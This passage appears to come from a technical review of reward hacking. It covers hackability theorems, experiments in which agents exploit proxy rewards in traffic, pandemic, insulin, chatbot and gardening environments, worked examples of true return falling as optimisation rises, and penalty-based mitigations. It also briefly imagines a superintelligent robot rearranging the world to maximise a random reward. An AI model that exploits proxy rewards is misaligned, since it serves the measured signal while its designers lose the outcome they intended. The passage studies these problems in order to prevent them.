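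Agents hacked only five of these nine proxies, but this doesn't show that hackability is a poor predictor of hacking, because the other four may not have been hackable. Theorem 1 implies that nearly every proxy that differs from the true reward is hackable, but only when the set of policies has volume. The traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators have very large or infinite state spaces, and the policies that a neural network can represent there have no volume. The experiments also don't show that the other four proxies were safe, since a more capable agent might have hacked them. Five in nine is not an estimate of how often hacking happens either, because the researchers designed the proxies to study it.

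### Random proxies in finite environments

Karwowski and colleagues came closest to testing the theorem in its own setting. They used finite environments, which were grids, grids with a cliff, trees, and random environments with 2 to 512 states. They drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then made ten proxies by blending the two in different proportions. Policies could be stochastic, so every proxy was hackable except in rare equivalent or trivial cases.

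They varied the optimisation pressure by training on the proxy with a bonus for randomness and gradually reducing the bonus. The policy is almost uniformly random with the largest bonus and optimal for the proxy with none. Across 30,400 data points, the true return peaked and then dropped in 19.3 percent of cases. The drop tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, when the agent had more actions, and when the discount factor was closer to 1. The number of states made little difference.

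The geometry of visit counts explains why most hackable proxies did no harm. If the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees, moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises the true return until the path reaches a face of the solid of visit counts. The path then has to turn and follow the face, and the new direction may lower the true return. The same can happen at each further face.

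Karwowski and colleagues also worked out when to stop training on the proxy. If the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy, a change of policy can lower the true return only if the proxy gain, per unit of distance in visit counts, is less than sin θ times the steepest possible gain. At 18 degrees, the angle in the earlier two-state example, training cannot lower the true return while the proxy gain is at least 31 percent of the steepest. Stopping at that point prevented every drop in their experiments, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the attainable true reward on average, depending on the environment.

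The figure of 19.3 percent depends on how the proxies were drawn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed theirs to do harm. In each of three small random environments, they picked a policy from the bottom quarter by true return and added a bonus to the rewards for only the three state-action pairs it visited most. They made the bonus large enough that the best policy for the proxy was also in the bottom quarter. These policies were at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles of true return.

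### Small errors that ruin and large errors that help

Even a small error can do this kind of damage. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study a designer who slightly rewards a means to an end as if it were an end in itself. Their environment has three states. The agent waits in a common state, where the reward is 0 and an attempt to leave succeeds with probability ε at each step. Leaving takes it to an instrumental state, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to a terminal goal, which gives a reward of M, and then return to the common state.

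Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. The best policy always moves on. One cycle lasts 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the proxy gives 1 instead of −1 in the instrumental state, a cycle earns 21 under the proxy, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 1 per step. An agent that optimises the proxy therefore stays there and gets a true average reward of −1 per step, the worst possible in this environment.

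The paper measures such errors by blending the true reward with the value function, which scores each state by the rewards a good policy can expect from there on. With these numbers, a blend with about 6 percent value is enough to make the agent stay. The paper also proves that a standard way of learning rewards from human choices can recover the value function if people compare single steps with the future in mind. The theorem covers only this environment and uses average rather than discounted reward. The paper suggests that the danger arises where highly rewarded states are hard to revisit and useful but unpleasant intermediate states are easy to stay in.

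Some errors in a proxy can help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient, the usual method for training language models by reinforcement learning, on a bandit whose arms are the possible outputs. In one of its cases the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. If the initial policy produces the mediocre output much more often than the best one, training on the true reward first concentrates on the mediocre output and can stall there for an arbitrarily long time. With a proxy that gives the mediocre output −1 as well, training goes directly to the best output.

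This proxy is hackable over all stochastic policies. A policy that always produces the mediocre output has a proxy return of −1 and a true return of 0.8. A policy that produces the best output a tenth of the time and a bad one otherwise has a return of −0.8 under both rewards. Yet the agent reaches the best output sooner when trained on the proxy than on the true reward. Conversely, training on an equivalent proxy can go badly. Multiplying the true reward by 0.001 leaves the order of policies unchanged but makes exact gradient training a thousand times slower.

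Shang and colleagues call some other errors benign. Outputs that score below the initial policy's average proxy reward usually don't gain probability during training, so errors in their scores rarely matter. Errors on very improbable outputs are also harmless for a while, but the guarantee that they are harmless weakens exponentially with training time. For example, suppose rewards are wrong by up to 2, the model's output features have length 1, and training lasts for one unit of time. The initial policy must then give the misjudged outputs a total probability of less than about one in two million to keep the trained policy within 0.01 of the one the true reward would have produced.

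To test what this means for choosing a reward model, they then trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model, kept out of training, as the true reward. Reward models are normally judged by their accuracy, meaning how often they rank the best of several responses first. A modified score that doesn't penalize errors likely to be benign usually predicted the gain in true reward better than standard accuracy did. But its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so even a count of misranked outputs adjusted for harm only weakly predicts the result of training.

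### How hard optimisation pushes

A proxy that helps under light optimisation can do harm under heavy optimisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into true quality and a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward. In a small example from the paper, training lowers true quality even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

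As another example, suppose a model produces outputs A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0. The proxy is wrong only about C, which the model rarely produces, so the two rewards have a correlation of 0.92 on the model's own outputs. Optimisation with strength β multiplies each output's probability by e^(β × proxy reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This is the exact solution to maximising the proxy with a KL penalty of weight 1/β.

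| Strength β | Probability of C | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 1.89 | 0.11 |

The pair of rewards is hackable at every strength, but the model is much better than at the start if the engineer stops at strength 2 and much worse if the engineer continues to 6.

Here the true return changes direction only once, which fits the single-turn theorem of Khalaf and colleagues. They state it for any bounded, non-negative true reward and any method controlled by one number, provided that raising the number makes high-scoring responses relatively more likely and that the rate of change of a response's log-probability increases with the response's score.

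The theorem as printed is too general. Suppose the proxy scores of a model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Responses that score between 0.7 and 0.99, or above 0.99999, have a true reward of 1, and all others have 0. If best-of-n sampling picks the response with the highest proxy score, the expected true reward is 0.29 for one sample, 0.88 for 10, 0.01 for 1,000 and almost exactly 1 for a million, so it changes direction twice. Under best-of-n, the expected true reward changes direction at most once if the true reward, as a function of the proxy score, does too. Without that assumption, a designer who sees the true reward start to fall or recover can't be sure that it won't reverse again. The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary training, which can change a policy in many directions at once.

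How far the true return falls also depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) discusses earlier work in which selecting for extreme proxy scores mostly selects for errors if very large gaps between proxy and goal are more common than very large values of the goal. A KL penalty may not help in that case, because some policies have a very high proxy return, a small penalty and a low true return.

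A model can also be optimised heavily on a proxy without its true return falling. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trains a legal-reasoning model on a proxy that scores surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward, which depends on correctness, stayed close to zero. A run like this wastes the training but doesn't lower the true reward, so a definition based on inversions doesn't count it as hacking.

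Theory suggests that a flat result is less likely when an agent is very capable. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues compare two humanoid robots. One follows an untrained network, so it falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and maximises a randomly chosen reward, so it rearranges the world to increase that reward. Neither robot does what people want, but only the second is competent enough to be dangerous.

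### How much a trusted policy covers

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition, which compares the trained policy with a reference or base policy, in five environments, three of them adapted from Pan and colleagues. In each, they trained policies on the proxy alone and on the proxy with a penalty for visiting states and actions in different proportions from the base policy. The table gives the median true return over five runs, with traffic and insulin returns in thousands. Higher is better.

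| Environment | What is wrong with the proxy | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | average speed instead of commute time | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | leaves out political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | cost of treatment instead of health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | smaller reward model instead of a larger one | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
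| Tomato watering | a sprinkler makes all plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone produced a worse policy than the base policy in all five environments. But Laidlaw and colleagues chose these environments as known examples of reward hacking, so five out of five doesn't estimate a general rate, and neither does five out of nine. The insulin result doesn't replicate the earlier one, because Pan and colleagues had the proxy and the true reward the other way around.

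In the last two columns, the proxies were the same and equally hackable, but with the penalty the policies beat the base policy every time. However, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by looking at the true return, which a designer normally can't do.

They derived the penalty from a lower bound on the true return. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give a sharper version. Shift and scale both rewards so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the states and actions that the base policy visits, and let r be their correlation there. The true reward is then r times the proxy, plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Let g be how much a new policy raises the proxy return in these units. The shift in visits is measured by χ², the sum over all state-action pairs of (new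 share − base share)² / base share. Then

rise in true return ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

The right-hand side is positive exactly when g² is greater than (1 − r²)χ². Since g can be at most √χ², the proxy gain must exceed a fraction √(1 − r²) of its maximum. That fraction is 44 percent when the correlation is 0.9 and 92 percent when it is 0.4, so at the lower correlation nearly all of the change in behaviour has to go towards raising the proxy.

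In the three-output example, 1 − r² is 0.145. At strength 2, g² is 0.93, which is greater than (1 − r²)χ² at 0.24, so the true return must have risen. At strength 4, g² is 3.73, slightly less than (1 − r²)χ² at 3.89, so the bound no longer guarantees an increase, and the true return is in fact below its starting value.

If the new policy visits a state-action pair that the base policy never visits, χ² is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Liu and colleagues found that this happens in practice with the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, which estimates the shift in visits with a second neural network. That network had too little training, so the resulting policies still spent time in places the base policy never reached. Training it longer reduced this considerably.

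Liu and colleagues also train policies against the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. In the same five environments, their policies had competitive true returns and better worst-case returns than the earlier method. However, these returns leave out runs that reach uncovered states, which are the runs where an error in the proxy could do the most damage. They report the time spent in those states separately.

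### Counting inversions

Nearly all proxies are hackable once an agent can randomise, so a designer can predict little from hackability alone. The size of the proxy's errors, whether the trusted policy covers the places where they occur, and the optimisation pressure are all more informative. To test directly what inversions contribute, researchers could count every inversion in a finite environment, train from many starting policies, and record which inversions occur during training. Karwowski and colleagues have the environments and the training runs but don't count inversions, while Skalse and colleagues have software that lists every possible ordering of a finite set of policies but don't train agents.

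The two-state environment is small enough to try this by hand, with true reward (0, 1.5, 2, 1.5) and proxy (0, 3, 2, 1). If p and q, the probabilities of leaving state 0 and state 1, can each be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, there are 25 policies and 300 pairs of policies. Of these pairs, 21 are inversions, and the worst lowers the true return by 0.5.

Now let an agent improve the proxy by gradient ascent on p and q. At any point where both can still change, the true return changes at a rate proportional to

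(1 + 2q)²(1 + q)(3 + 2q) + p(1 + 2p)²(2p − 1)

The first term is at least 3 and the second is at least about −0.31, so the true return always rises. It still rises when p or q has reached 1 and only the other can change. The proxy is hackable, but this algorithm never hacks it from any starting policy.

An algorithm that adjusts logits, as policy networks usually do, can also hack the same proxy. Logits are unbounded numbers that a formula converts into probabilities. The agent then learns very slowly about actions it almost never takes. Suppose it starts with p = 0.001 and q = 0.5. Training raises q faster than p, so the agent leaves state 1 more often and then gets stuck in state 0, where staying earns nothing. The true return falls by less than 0.01, then recovers as p catches up. The inversions are the same for both algorithms, so counting them doesn't distinguish the two.

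A computer could repeat this comparison in larger environments. With 10 states and 2 actions there are 1,024 deterministic policies and about 524,000 pairs of policies, all of which are easy to check. With 20 states there are about 550 billion pairs, so researchers would have to sample them. Running several algorithms on each environment would show whether proxies with more or larger inversions are hacked more often, and how much of the difference depends on the algorithm and its starting policy.
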